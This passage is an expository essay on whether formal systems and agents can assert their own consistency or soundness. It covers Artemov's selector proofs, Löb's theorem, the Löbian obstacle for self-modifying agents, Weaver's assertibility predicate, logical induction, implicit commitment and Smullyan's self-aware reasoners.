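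If PA is consistent, it proves every C(n) by a finite calculation. Artemov also requires a program, called a selector, that takes n and constructs a PA proof of C(n), and a single PA proof that the selector succeeds for every n.

A simple example extends PA with consistency statements through all finite stages, like the better players in the truth-telling game. Any proof in the combined theory uses axioms from only finitely many stages, and the next consistency axiom implies that this proof does not end in 0 = 1. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what was wrong with this as a proof, inside the theory, that the theory is consistent. Artemov answered that nothing was wrong with it, since it doesn't derive the theory's own consistency sentence.

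PA itself has no consistency axioms to draw on, so Artemov uses partial definitions of truth. PA can't define truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but it can define truth for all sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a PA proof D, the selector works as follows:

1. Find a level of complexity high enough to cover every line of D.
2. Construct the definition of truth for that level.
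3. Prove in PA that every line of D is true by this definition.
4. Prove in PA that 0 = 1 is not true by this definition.
5. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

PA proves that this procedure always works, meaning that for every n, the selector produces a PA proof of C(n). For any particular n, PA also proves C(n) itself, using the proof that the selector produces. But to derive Con(PA), PA would have to infer C(n) from "PA proves C(n)" for all n at once. That would require a general form of reflection, which Löb's theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

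### Is this a proof of consistency?

In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, Artemov (2025) argues that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency. PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain non-standard elements, which are larger than every ordinary number. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is false in some of these structures, because a non-standard element there counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although no actual proof has such a code. Artemov concludes that the list represents consistency in PA and the single sentence Con(PA) does not.

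The same paper gives grounds for an objection. To compare the list with Con(PA), Artemov expresses "every sentence on the list is true" in arithmetic, and PA proves that this is equivalent to Con(PA), the sentence he says is too strong. The point about non-standard elements also applies to every "for every number" sentence in arithmetic, and we don't usually conclude that such sentences fail to be about the ordinary numbers. Artemov agrees that the list and Con(PA) are equivalent when we interpret them in the ordinary numbers.

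A second difficulty is that a much simpler selector also meets the formal definition. It checks whether n codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. If not, it turns that calculation into a proof of C(n). If so, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so the selector extends the proof of 0 = 1 to a proof of C(n), even though C(n) is false. PA can verify that this always works. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that the same construction works for any theory that has a computable list of axioms and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. This includes inconsistent theories, so the formal result alone is not evidence of consistency.

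Artemov described this selector but does not accept it as a consistency proof. In his view, the selector must come from a sound informal argument that the given proof contains no contradiction. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he replies that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem relies on a similar judgement to reject Rosser's predicate as an expression of provability. The comparison is fair, but it means that the case for consistency depends mostly on the informal argument.

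Artemov's method, which uses partial definitions of truth, applies to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, including the self-hating theory U. U therefore proves, in his sense, its own list of consistency sentences, while also proving that a contradiction follows from its axioms. Artemov acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

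Grobner extends the method to set theory and interprets it more modestly. In his view, selector proofs establish something between proofs of the separate instances and a proof of the universal sentence, and they do not challenge Gödel's theorem.

### What selector proofs can establish

Selector proofs are not always trivial. In 2019 Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). With such a proof, PA could prove that if PA proves its own inconsistency, PA is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove its own inconsistency, which it does not do if it proves no false existence claims. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) treats this as a firm upper limit on Artemov's programme, but finds that PA has selector proofs of consistency for some theories stronger than PA. These theories add to PA a statement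 called "slow consistency", which is weaker than Con(PA) but still unprovable in PA.

Gadsby also showed that a selector proof yields the universal sentence if PA proves that the selector always uses axioms from one fixed finite part of PA. PA can prove that this part proves only truths about the cases in question, so PA can derive the universal sentence. For the consistency list, that sentence would be Con(PA). Gödel's theorem therefore rules out consistency proofs whose selectors provably stay within a fixed finite part, and Artemov's selector has to use more and more axioms as the proofs it examines become more complex.

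We could add a rule for inferring the universal sentence from any selector proof, but the resulting theory would be stronger than PA and would prove Con(PA). *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), Artemov's first paper on the subject, rejects such a rule because it goes beyond PA.

Artemov thinks his result removes a supposed logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. For the plain program that lists PA's theorems, the counterpart of his list consists of the sentences "A prints no contradictory pair within n steps", one for each n. If PA is consistent, the program prints all of them, and it also prints the statement that PA proves them all. But it never prints Con(A), because PA cannot infer that every instance is true from the fact that every instance is provable. From each instance we learn only what we could learn by running the program for n steps and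 reading its output.

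## Why claiming to be truthful is harder than claiming to be consistent

Con(A) rules out only inconsistency. A checking agent that runs on false axioms can print 0 = 1 and still truthfully assert its own consistency. Anyone who relies on an agent's output will also want to know whether that output is true.

The language of arithmetic has no formula for truth, so an agent can't claim in a single sentence that everything it prints is true. It can make the claim piecemeal, with one conditional for each sentence S:

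> Prints_A(S) → S

Together these conditionals form the reflection schema for A. The schema also covers consistency, since S and not-S cannot both be true.

### A conditional that PA cannot prove

For the plain program that lists PA's theorems, Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove only the schema's conditionals for sentences it already proves. Löb's theorem does not apply to the checking agent, which fails one of the derivability conditions. But a simpler argument applies to every agent that prints all the theorems of PA, provided that PA is consistent.

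The argument uses the sentence D from the truth-telling game. PA proves that D is equivalent to "A never prints D". Suppose PA proves Prints_A(D) → D.

1. By the choice of D, PA also proves that if D is true, A does not print D. So PA proves that if A prints D, then A does not print D.
2. It follows that A never prints D. This is equivalent to D, so PA proves D.
3. A prints every theorem of PA, so it prints D.
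4. PA then proves Prints_A(D), as it does for any sentence that A prints.
5. PA now proves both that A prints D and that A never prints D, so PA is inconsistent.

This argument uses only one derivability condition, D1, at step 4, and the checking agent satisfies it. So PA proves that this agent never contradicts itself, but cannot prove that if the agent prints D, then D is true.

PA proves the checking agent's conditional for every sentence S that it can prove or refute. The conditional is trivial if PA proves S, and it follows from Con(A) if PA refutes S. With a stronger check, PA can prove the conditional for a few more sentences. Visser's modified Bernardi–Montagna system provably never prints Con(PA), so PA proves the conditional for Con(PA), even though PA cannot prove Con(PA) itself. Because this proof relies on the system never printing Con(PA), the conditional gives no reason to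 believe Con(PA).

### An agent that prints its own reflection schema

An agent may print conditionals that PA does not prove, just as the exempting agent prints a Con(A) that PA does not prove. For example, suppose A prints the theorems of PA, the conditional Prints_A(S) → S for every sentence S, and nothing else.

If PA's axioms are true, everything this agent prints is true. Suppose A prints a false sentence, and take a shortest one. It is not a theorem of PA, so it must be Prints_A(S) → S for some S. This conditional is false only if A prints S and S is false. But S is shorter than the conditional, so the conditional was not a shortest false sentence that A prints.

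So an agent can truthfully print its whole reflection schema without an exemption, but it can't truthfully print everything that follows from the schema. The conditional for D implies D, by the first two steps of the argument above, and printing D would make it false. A program that printed everything that follows from PA and its own reflection schema would be a formal system that proves its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.

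This restriction matters little to a player in the truth-telling game but much more to an agent that acts on its conclusions, because such an agent wants to reason from the claim that its conclusions are true.

### Whether to keep a deduction engine

Christiano described such an agent in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. It knows its environment completely, so every question it faces is mathematical, and it bases its decisions on a deduction engine that proves mathematical statements. The engine uses energy, which the agent could save by replacing the engine with a program that evaluates statements pseudo-randomly. Christiano asked why the agent shouldn't do this.

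He gave the example of a choice between two boxes. One holds a nickel and the other kills the agent. Call them the left box and the right box. Before the agent works out which is which, it considers whether to consult the engine or guess. The engine is useful if the following holds, along with the same statement for the right box:

> If the engine outputs "the left box is better", then the left box is better.

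By Löb's theorem, an engine that proves this also proves that the left box is better, whatever the boxes contain. If it proves the corresponding statement about the right box, it also proves that the right box is better.

A reader objected that the agent does not need such statements. It can deduce that a random evaluator would make its future choices random, and that random choices rarely have the best results, so it will keep the engine. On this view, the agent trusts its engine in the sense that it uses the engine to predict what would happen without it. The reader also asked why the agent can deduce the consequences of opening a box without first proving that deduction is useful, but needs that proof when choosing between deducing and guessing.

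The objection is right that the agent can work out how badly guessing would go, but the agent also has to work out how well the engine would do. It could run the engine on these two boxes, but then it would already have spent the energy. To decide beforehand, it needs to know that the engine's answer will be correct, whatever it is, and that takes both conditionals. Another reader pointed out that the engine can prove that the random evaluator produces falsehoods, but cannot prove this about itself. That might justify keeping the engine until someone proves it faulty, but the same rule would also keep a faulty engine whose faults nobody can prove.

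Con(A) doesn't help with this choice. If the engine is a checking agent, PA proves that it will never output both "the left box is better" and its negation. But a coin toss also gives only one answer, and that answer can be wrong.

### Approving a successor

The same difficulty arises when a program evaluates a possible rewrite of itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. In one version, the machine has a fixed time to solve a problem and spends half of it searching for a new program and a proof that the new program would do better.

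Suppose the machine finds a program like itself but with a faster proof checker. The new program can examine more proofs in the same time, but it will use those proofs to choose further rewrites. To show that switching is an improvement, the machine therefore has to show that any rewrite the new program accepts will be an improvement too. It can do this for a rewrite whose proof it already has, but a faster checker is useful because it can examine proofs that the machine has no time to examine. To cover those proofs, it needs the general claim that whatever the new program proves about its rewrites is true.

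This informal argument shows only that a Gödel machine cannot use the obvious justification for the rewrite. The machine might find another justification, so the argument does not rule out self-improvement.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem a general form and called it the Löbian obstacle. Their announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats. The obstacle arises as follows:

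1. A parent agent reasons in PA and takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in PA.
3. Building the successor is itself an action. The parent does not know what the successor will do, so it has to prove that any action b the successor takes will achieve the goal.
4. The parent knows that if the successor takes action b, then PA proves "b achieves the goal".
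5. To conclude that b achieves the goal, the parent needs the conditional Prov(b achieves the goal) → b achieves the goal.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it already proves that b achieves the goal.

The parent can therefore approve the successor only if it can evaluate in advance every action the successor might take that it cannot rule out. If it can do that, it has little need for a successor.

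A parent with a stronger system can approve a successor with a weaker one. For example, a parent that reasons in PA plus PA's reflection schema can approve a successor that reasons in PA. But that successor cannot approve another agent that reasons in PA. Starting with a stronger system allows more generations, each weaker than the one before.

### Would consistency be enough?

Suppose the parent does not have the reflection schema but may assume that PA is consistent. Whether this helps depends on the goal.

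Consistency is enough when the goal is that something never happens, such as a machine overheating, provided that a program can check each moment. If the claim "the machine never overheats" were false, a finite calculation would find a moment when it overheats, so PA would refute the claim. Therefore, if PA is consistent and proves the claim, the claim is true. The same holds for goals with a deadline, because PA can settle these by calculation.

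Consistency is not enough if the goal is for something to happen eventually, with no deadline, because a consistent theory can prove false claims of this kind. The self-hating theory U, for instance, proves that there is a PA proof of 0 = 1. To rule out this error in PA, the parent would have to prove that PA does not prove not-Con(PA). This amounts to proving that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, which a parent that reasons in PA plus Con(PA) cannot do.

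The checking agent's Con(A) helps even less. The argument about the overheating machine assumed that if the successor proves a false claim, it will also list the refutation. But a checking agent skips the refutation if the false claim came first. D states that something never happens, and PA cannot prove the conditional for D.

| What the parent assumes | Is the successor right that something never happens? | Is the successor right that something eventually happens? |
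| --- | --- | --- |
| the successor never prints a sentence and its negation | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| PA is consistent | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| PA's reflection schema | guaranteed | guaranteed |

Con(A) alone therefore does not remove the obstacle. Con(PA) removes part of it for one generation, but the parent then reasons in PA plus Con(PA), while its successor reasons only in PA. The exempting agent's Con(A) is equivalent to Con(PA), but that agent prints none of the further consequences, so it cannot use Con(A) if it acts only on what it prints.

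### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes four situations in which an agent that may act only after establishing a certain sentence S is unable to act, although it apparently should be:

- An assistant that reasons in the same system reports that it has proved S. The agent now knows Prov(S), but it can't infer S without checking the proof line by line.
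- The agent has a short proof that S is provable, but the proof of S itself is too long to write out.
- S has the form "every number has property F". The agent proves that each instance is provable, but it can't prove S.
- The agent proves "S or Prov(S)", but neither half on its own.

We could change the rules so that Prov(S) permits any action that S permits. This handles the assistant and the very long proof, but not the other two situations. We also can't design a consistent system containing PA that always infers a general statement from the provability of its instances. Such a system proves that each instance of its own consistency is provable, by the argument behind the trivial selector, so it would prove its own consistency.

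Ignoring provability predicates altogether would be worse. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the references to proof, this becomes "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

Weaver instead adds a predicate Assertible(S), which means that S has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include S → Assertible(S), called "capture", but not its converse, Assertible(S) → S, called "release". Weaver considers release circular because accepting it means trusting every justification, including those that rely on release. The logic is intuitionistic, so it does not assume "S or not-S" for sentences that contain the new predicate.

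To see how this avoids paradox, take a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, capture would make L assertible, which contradicts L. So the theory proves not-L, which is equivalent to "it is not the case that L is not assertible". In intuitionistic logic, this does not imply that L is assertible. Adding release would make the theory inconsistent, because not-L would then imply that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L.

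Weaver adds the predicate to PA, together with an axiom stating that the theory's other axioms are all assertible. The resulting theory proves that each of its theorems is assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. If PA's axioms are true, the theory proves no false sentence of arithmetic and never proves that such a sentence is assertible. A consistent starting theory would not be enough to guarantee this. If the construction starts from U, which is consistent, the extended theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, because U proves that 0 = 1 has a proof.

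Weaver then adopts the rule that Assertible(S) permits any action that S permits. This covers all four situations. For example, if the agent proves "S or Prov(S)", S is assertible in either case, so the agent may act.

The agent never has to infer S from Assertible(S). The designer in effect makes that inference by choosing the rule, and so has to trust the theory on other grounds. The agent also asserts only that Con(A) is assertible, which is weaker than asserting Con(A).

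*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) proves the consistency of a small system, without arithmetic, that combines assertibility with predicates for truth and meaningfulness. The system still excludes release as an implication, though it has a rule for inferring S after proving that S is assertible. Weaver compares accepting the implication to having an axiom system that affirms its own consistency. The system also refutes the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible, which Weaver takes to mean that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. The 2013 axioms have the same consequence, so an agent that uses them can assert that its consistency is assertible, but cannot assert that a contradiction is unassertible.

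A successor that acts on its own is harder to handle than an assistant that only proves theorems, because the parent has to approve all of the successor's future judgements at once. Weaver's solution gives each agent a different standard. The first agent acts if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible k₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The second agent uses k₂, which is one less than k₁, and the number drops by one with each later agent. When the second agent acts, it has proved that the goal is assertible k₂ times over. The first agent can prove that all such theorems are assertible, which makes the goal assertible k₂ + 1 = k₁ times over, as the first agent's standard requires.

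With ordinary numbers, the sequence k₁, k₂, ... would eventually reach zero. Weaver avoids this by leaving the values unspecified. Any finite set of the axioms about these values holds if k₁ is large enough, so the axioms are jointly consistent. Weaver calls this reasoning nonstandard and says two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff are similar in this respect. He thinks such reasoning is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

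### Keeping the belief in soundness outside the logic

Morgan Rogers argued in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that the problem comes from treating an agent as a purely formal system. Whether an agent's conclusions are true depends on what its symbols refer to, and no formal system can guarantee that this interpretation is right. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason flawlessly and still reach false conclusions about a game. Rogers concluded that every agent must believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound. The agent can believe the same of proofs it receives from others, so the obstacle disappears.

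A reader replied that this just creates a new system. Let L be the original logic, and let L′ be L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, so it still cannot trust agents like itself. Rogers answered that the successor need not believe that L is sound, as long as it acts on valid proofs in L. The reader also asked how the new agent would behave differently from the agent in the original problem, since Rogers had said its reasoning would not change.

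Rogers's answer works for one generation. If the parent uses L′, it can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in L. But to decide whether to build a third agent, that successor must also believe that L is sound. If it acts on that belief, its decisions depend on L′, and the parent's belief does not cover them. The proposal describes a sensible attitude for the parent, but it does not provide an agent that can approve others like itself.

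### Trust in degrees

Christiano asked whether an agent could be 99 per cent confident in its reasoning. He suggested that an agent considers itself well calibrated about S if, for every p, the probability it assigns to "I will believe S with probability p, and S is true" is p times the probability it assigns to "I will believe S with probability p". He thought Löb's theorem rules this out as an exact requirement, because the case p = 1 leads back to the reflection schema. He therefore proposed allowing an error of 0.01 in the factor p.

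Yudkowsky wanted more than high confidence, because the risk of failure recurs with each self-modification. With an independent one per cent risk at each of 100 modifications, the chance that all of them go well is only about 37 per cent. A proof carries no such risk if its axioms are true. He acknowledged that the agents in the paper were far from realistic, but thought that anyone who could not solve the simple version of the problem was unlikely to solve the realistic one.

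In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a probabilistic counterpart to the forbidden truth predicate. Let P(S) be the probability an agent assigns to S. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, it is consistent to require, for all numbers a and b:

> If a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1.

The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not their exact values. This lets it handle the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 30 per cent". An agent that knew it assigned exactly 30 per cent would also know that the sentence was false. Under the weaker requirement, the agent assigns 30 per cent but remains unsure whether the exact value is slightly above or below that.

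The announcement warned that this did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, and nobody had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use them. The principle also concerns what the agent knows about its probabilities, not whether it should rely on them. One reader described an agent that satisfies the principle but still chooses badly. One option pays 5, and the other pays 10 unless some sentence is true. The agent gives that sentence a probability of 0.1, so the second option is worth about 9. But because the agent is almost certain to take the 5, the principle still allows it to believe that the sentence would probably be true if it took the second option.

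### What a logical inductor believes about itself

*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that can be computed. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day as more theorems come in. The probabilities act as market prices, and the defining requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. Let Pₙ(S) be the probability of S on day n. Three theorems about an inductor based on a consistent PA concern belief in consistency:

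- For any computable function f, Pₙ("PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols") tends to 1 as n grows.
- The same holds for any other consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, even one that proves Con(PA).
- For any efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories T₁, T₂, ..., the probability Pₙ("Tₙ is inconsistent") tends to 1.

A program that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would satisfy the first two. It would fail the third, because it would treat an inconsistent theory as consistent until then, whereas an inductor learns to recognize such theories early.

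None of this makes the inductor confident of Con(PA) itself. If PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), the probability the inductor assigns to it converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. As with Artemov's list of consistency sentences, the finite claims do not together establish the general one.

For the counterpart of D, let p be a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and let Dₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(Dₙ) < p". Then Pₙ(Dₙ) also converges, and its limit is p.

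The theorem closest to the reflection schema concerns the inductor's future beliefs. Let f(n) be a day later than n, where f is not too slow to compute, and let S₁, S₂, ... be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences. The thresholds pₙ are rational probabilities that may depend in a suitably computable way on the inductor's prices. The self-trust theorem states:

> Eₙ(1(Sₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(Sₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(P_f(n)(Sₙ) > pₙ))

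Here Eₙ is the expected value on day n, and 1(Sₙ) is 1 if Sₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is 0 if the later probability is at most pₙ, rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above pₙ, and stays at 1 after that. The interval lengths also form an efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers. The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right side only by an amount that vanishes as n grows. Roughly, the inductor's current probability for S, given that it will later assign S a probability above p, is at least p.

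The theorem needs the gradual rise because it would be false with a sharp threshold. Let Sₙ be the sentence "P_f(n)(Sₙ) < 0.5". If the later probability is at least 0.5, then Sₙ is false, and the inductor learns to treat it as false in that case.

Self-trust is also stronger than the requirement that today's probability equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Logical inductors also satisfy this requirement in the limit, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that a reasoner can meet it without trusting its future beliefs. For example, a reasoner might assign S a probability of 0.5 today and expect that tomorrow it will be certain of S if S is false and certain of not-S if S is true.

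These theorems describe what happens as n grows, but they put no limit on how long it takes. We could replace all of an inductor's probabilities on day 23 with zeros, and it would still be a logical inductor. So the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day, including the day an agent must decide whether to build a successor.

They also leave open how an agent with such beliefs should choose its actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties when they modify themselves. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made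 its observations.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes one of their assumptions about what the agent knows of its future choices. If the agent can misjudge the value of its future choice by at most ε, the possible advantage of modifying itself grows by at most ε. The error must still shrink to zero as the agent learns, which the result does not guarantee.

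## What could justify the assertion, and whether people are in the same position

The exempting agent's Con(A) is true if PA is consistent, but the agent prints it only because a programmer wrote it into the program. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would print the same sentence and be wrong. So seeing Con(A) in the output gives us no reason to believe it. For the assertion to be the agent's own, the agent would have to base it on something relevant to its truth, such as what the agent knows about its program, its record so far, or its reasons for accepting its axioms.

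### What an agent can learn from its own program

The recursion theorem gives an agent access to its own text, and the agent can reason in PA about what a program with that text will print. For the checking agent, this reasoning proves Con(A). For the exempting agent, it proves only that Con(A) is equivalent to Con(PA), so the agent still needs a reason to believe that PA is consistent. For the adding agent, it proves that Con(A) is false. An adding agent that studied its program before printing anything would find a conclusive reason to leave Con(A) out, but a program that acted on this reason would no longer be the adding agent.

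Knowing the printing rule therefore justifies asserting Con(A) only when the rule guarantees consistency. The checking agent has an excellent justification for Con(A), but Whittle's complaint about built-in consistency still applies, because this justification is no evidence for the agent's axioms.

The justification also depends on the machine actually running the program text that Con(A) is about, and no sentence of arithmetic states that it is. If a hardware fault made the machine skip the check, the proof of Con(A) would still be correct, but the machine could contradict itself. People are worse off, because nobody has the text of the program (if there is one) that produces their beliefs.

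### A record without contradictions

Suppose an agent has printed a million sentences and no contradictory pair has appeared. This is poor evidence for Con(A), because it doesn't distinguish the exempting agent from the adding agent. The adding agent would also have a clean record until it reached PA's proof of not-Con(A). If PA's axioms are true, its output up to then matches the exempting agent's, apart from the one sentence that each prints about itself.

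The first million sentences are not a random sample. The program takes proofs in order of their codes, so a contradiction that needs a very long proof cannot turn up early. A checking agent's record contains no contradictions, whatever its axioms are.

The history of logic also counts against relying on a clean record. *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* (Charlesworth, 2016) collects remarks on human fallibility, including Martin Davis's observation that Frege, Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser all proposed serious systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Mathematicians widely accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890.

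Long use makes it unlikely that PA has a contradiction with a short proof, since someone would probably have found it. But this evidence supports only a claim about proofs up to some length. Similarly, the logical inductor assigned high probability to such bounded claims without assigning probability 1 to Con(PA).

### Accepting the axioms

Most people who believe that PA is consistent rely on a different argument. The axioms are true, the rules lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is not true, so PA doesn't prove it. PA can't state this argument in full because it has no formula for truth. *Forever Undecided*, Raymond Smullyan's book of logic puzzles leading up to Gödel's theorems, stresses that we can prove that arithmetic is consistent, but not by a proof that can be formalized in arithmetic.

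Some philosophers go further and hold that accepting a theory already commits a person to its consistency. Solomon Feferman studied sequences of stronger and stronger systems, each implicit in the acceptance of the one before. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* states the thesis that believing a mathematical theory commits a person to further sentences the theory doesn't entail, such as its consistency sentence. *Reflecting on believability* reports a common argument for the thesis, which it finds in Leon Horsten's 2021 work and elsewhere, that it would be irrational to accept a theory but not its consistency. It adds that this step still needs justification, since the further sentences don't follow from the accepted theory.

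The commitment may also extend well beyond consistency. In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) recall their earlier result that seemingly weak assumptions about commitment lead to uniform reflection. For PA, this is the principle that whenever PA proves that a number has a property expressible in arithmetic, the number has that property. It implies Con(PA), because an inconsistent PA would prove 0 = 1, which is false.

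The most serious objection comes from Walter Dean, who argued in 2015 that principles like reflection may conflict with a person's reason for accepting the theory, as *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories* explains. For example, William Tait held that finitary reasoning, which deals only with finite objects and calculations, can prove exactly the theorems of a weak system called primitive recursive arithmetic. Suppose someone accepts that system because it contains only finitary reasoning. The system can't prove its own consistency, so on Tait's view their reason for accepting it doesn't extend to the claim that it is consistent. Brauer argues from mathematical certainty instead, and maintains that this version of the thesis avoids Dean's difficulties.

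Even if the thesis is right, it is better suited to passing on a justification than to creating one. Frege accepted the axioms of his *Grundgesetze*, so the thesis would have committed him to their consistency even though they were inconsistent. Someone who accepts the self-hating theory U already accepts that it is inconsistent, so a commitment to its consistency would give them contradictory commitments. A defender of the thesis can reply that this is a good reason not to accept U.

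Whether an agent can justify asserting Con(A) depends on what Con(A) amounts to. If the exempting agent has good reasons to accept PA, and these reasons extend to Con(PA), then they also justify its Con(A), because PA proves the two equivalent. This is the best case for an honest, nontrivial assertion. The same reasons would justify the adding agent in concluding that its Con(A) is false. A person can accept PA, then Con(PA), then the consistency of the two together, but no step in this sequence supports the closed agent's claim, which would also have to cover its own consequences.

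### Can people trust their own confidence?

One reader of Christiano's post on the truth-telling game questioned whether humans can be confident that whatever they are confident of is true. The reader argued that believing this statement first requires understanding it, which reveals that it refers to itself, because it is one of the things it is about. Löb's theorem can then turn this self-reference into a contradiction. Christiano replied only to the reader's other question, about strategy in the game.

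Something weaker than Löb's theorem is enough for the objection. Suppose Ana is confident that human confidence is never mistaken, and she considers the sentence "nobody is ever confident of this sentence". She can reason that if anyone were confident of it, it would be true, and so nobody would be confident of it. Therefore nobody is ever confident of it, which is what the sentence states. If she is now confident of her conclusion, the sentence is false and she has made a mistake. The same argument showed that an agent can't truthfully print everything that follows from its own reflection schema.

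Ana can avoid this conclusion, though. She might have been only fairly confident at the start, and her confidence might have dropped at each step of the argument. The claim that her confidence is always right is also much stronger than the claim that she never contradicts herself.

### Reasoners on the island of knights and knaves

Smullyan shows what it would take for the weaker claim to cause trouble too. His reasoners have beliefs instead of theorems, and Bp means that the reasoner believes p at some time. A reasoner of "type 4" satisfies these conditions for all p and q:

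- He believes every tautology, and if he believes p and p → q, he believes q.
- He believes that his beliefs are closed in this way: if Bp and B(p → q), then Bq.
- If he believes p, he believes Bp.
- He believes Bp → BBp.

The last three conditions are D2, D1 and D3 with belief in place of proof. The reasoner now visits an island where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and everyone is one or the other. He believes these rules. A native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the reasoner also believes that he is consistent, he can argue as follows:

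1. Suppose I come to believe that the native is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, namely that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. I will also believe that I do believe it, so I will be inconsistent.
3. I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
4. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.

The reasoner now believes that the native is a knight, and he knows that he believes it. But the native said that the reasoner would never believe this, so the reasoner also concludes that the native is not a knight. His belief in his own consistency has led him to contradictory beliefs.

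The reasoner could have avoided this by giving up his belief in the rules of the island. That isn't possible for PA, because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that plays the same role as the native's remark, and PA proves the required equivalence.

Smullyan finds related results for reasoners who know less about themselves. He calls a reasoner "peculiar" if, for some p, he believes p and also believes that he doesn't believe p. He doubts that a person could really be in this state, but it isn't a logical contradiction. In each case below, the reasoner believes some sentence of the form "p if and only if I never believe p":

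| What the reasoner is like | What he believes about himself | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| believes all tautologies and applies modus ponens | he is never wrong | he becomes peculiar, and so has a false belief |
| also believes Bp → Bq whenever he believes p → q | he is never peculiar | he becomes peculiar |
| meets every type 4 condition except perhaps the last | he is never peculiar | he becomes inconsistent |
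| type 4 | he is consistent | he becomes inconsistent |

*Forever Undecided* also describes a consistent type 4 reasoner who believes the formalized version of Löb's theorem about himself and never believes Bp without also believing p. According to the book, he will never believe that he is consistent or that he is inconsistent. The self-hating theory U does prove its own inconsistency, but only because it proves that 0 = 1 is provable and does not prove 0 = 1.

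People don't meet these conditions. Smullyan admits that even believing every tautology would take something like immortality. That alone doesn't make people safe, because the argument uses only a few instances of each condition, and a patient visitor could go through it in a minute. But because people don't meet the conditions in full, they can stop partway, either by declining to draw the conclusion at step 4, as the exempting agent would skip one sentence, or by treating the approaching contradiction as a reason to doubt the rules of the island.

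### Beliefs and what follows from them

Schwarz argues that if a program can list someone's beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with PA, then they can't include the arithmetical sentence stating that PA deduces no contradiction from them. The argument doesn't assume that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Schwarz doesn't think the believer has to be a machine, and suggests it is enough if they know what they believe, so that whenever they believe something they also believe that they believe it. He took the argument to show, or at least seem to show, that nobody can consistently believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent.

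In April 2026 a commenter on his blog found a gap. "My mathematical beliefs are consistent" isn't obviously a mathematical belief. Someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 might also believe, as a fact about themselves, that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. This causes no problem, because they have no belief about the long arithmetical sentence that codes this fact. The commenter also gave a reason to think people never believe that sentence. The obvious way to write it includes the code numbers of all one's beliefs, and a sentence containing a large numeral normally has a code larger than that number. So the sentence would have a larger code than any of those beliefs, and couldn't be one of them.

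Two days later Schwarz agreed there was a gap. He still suspected a real paradox, and thought it odd in itself that the sentence can't even follow from one's beliefs.

The commenter's point about size doesn't apply to programs, because they can contain short instructions for rebuilding their own text. It applies to people only if there is no comparably short description of what a person believes, as the commenter more or less acknowledged. The commenter's other point seems right, and it resembles the earlier one about hardware. A person's belief in their own consistency becomes a claim about arithmetic only when someone produces a program and the person accepts that it describes them.

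Schwarz's argument also doesn't rule out the counterpart of Con(A), the weaker claim that one never believes both a sentence and its negation.

### The preface paradox

A careful person also has an ordinary reason not to claim that their beliefs are consistent. In David Makinson's 1965 example, an author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes.

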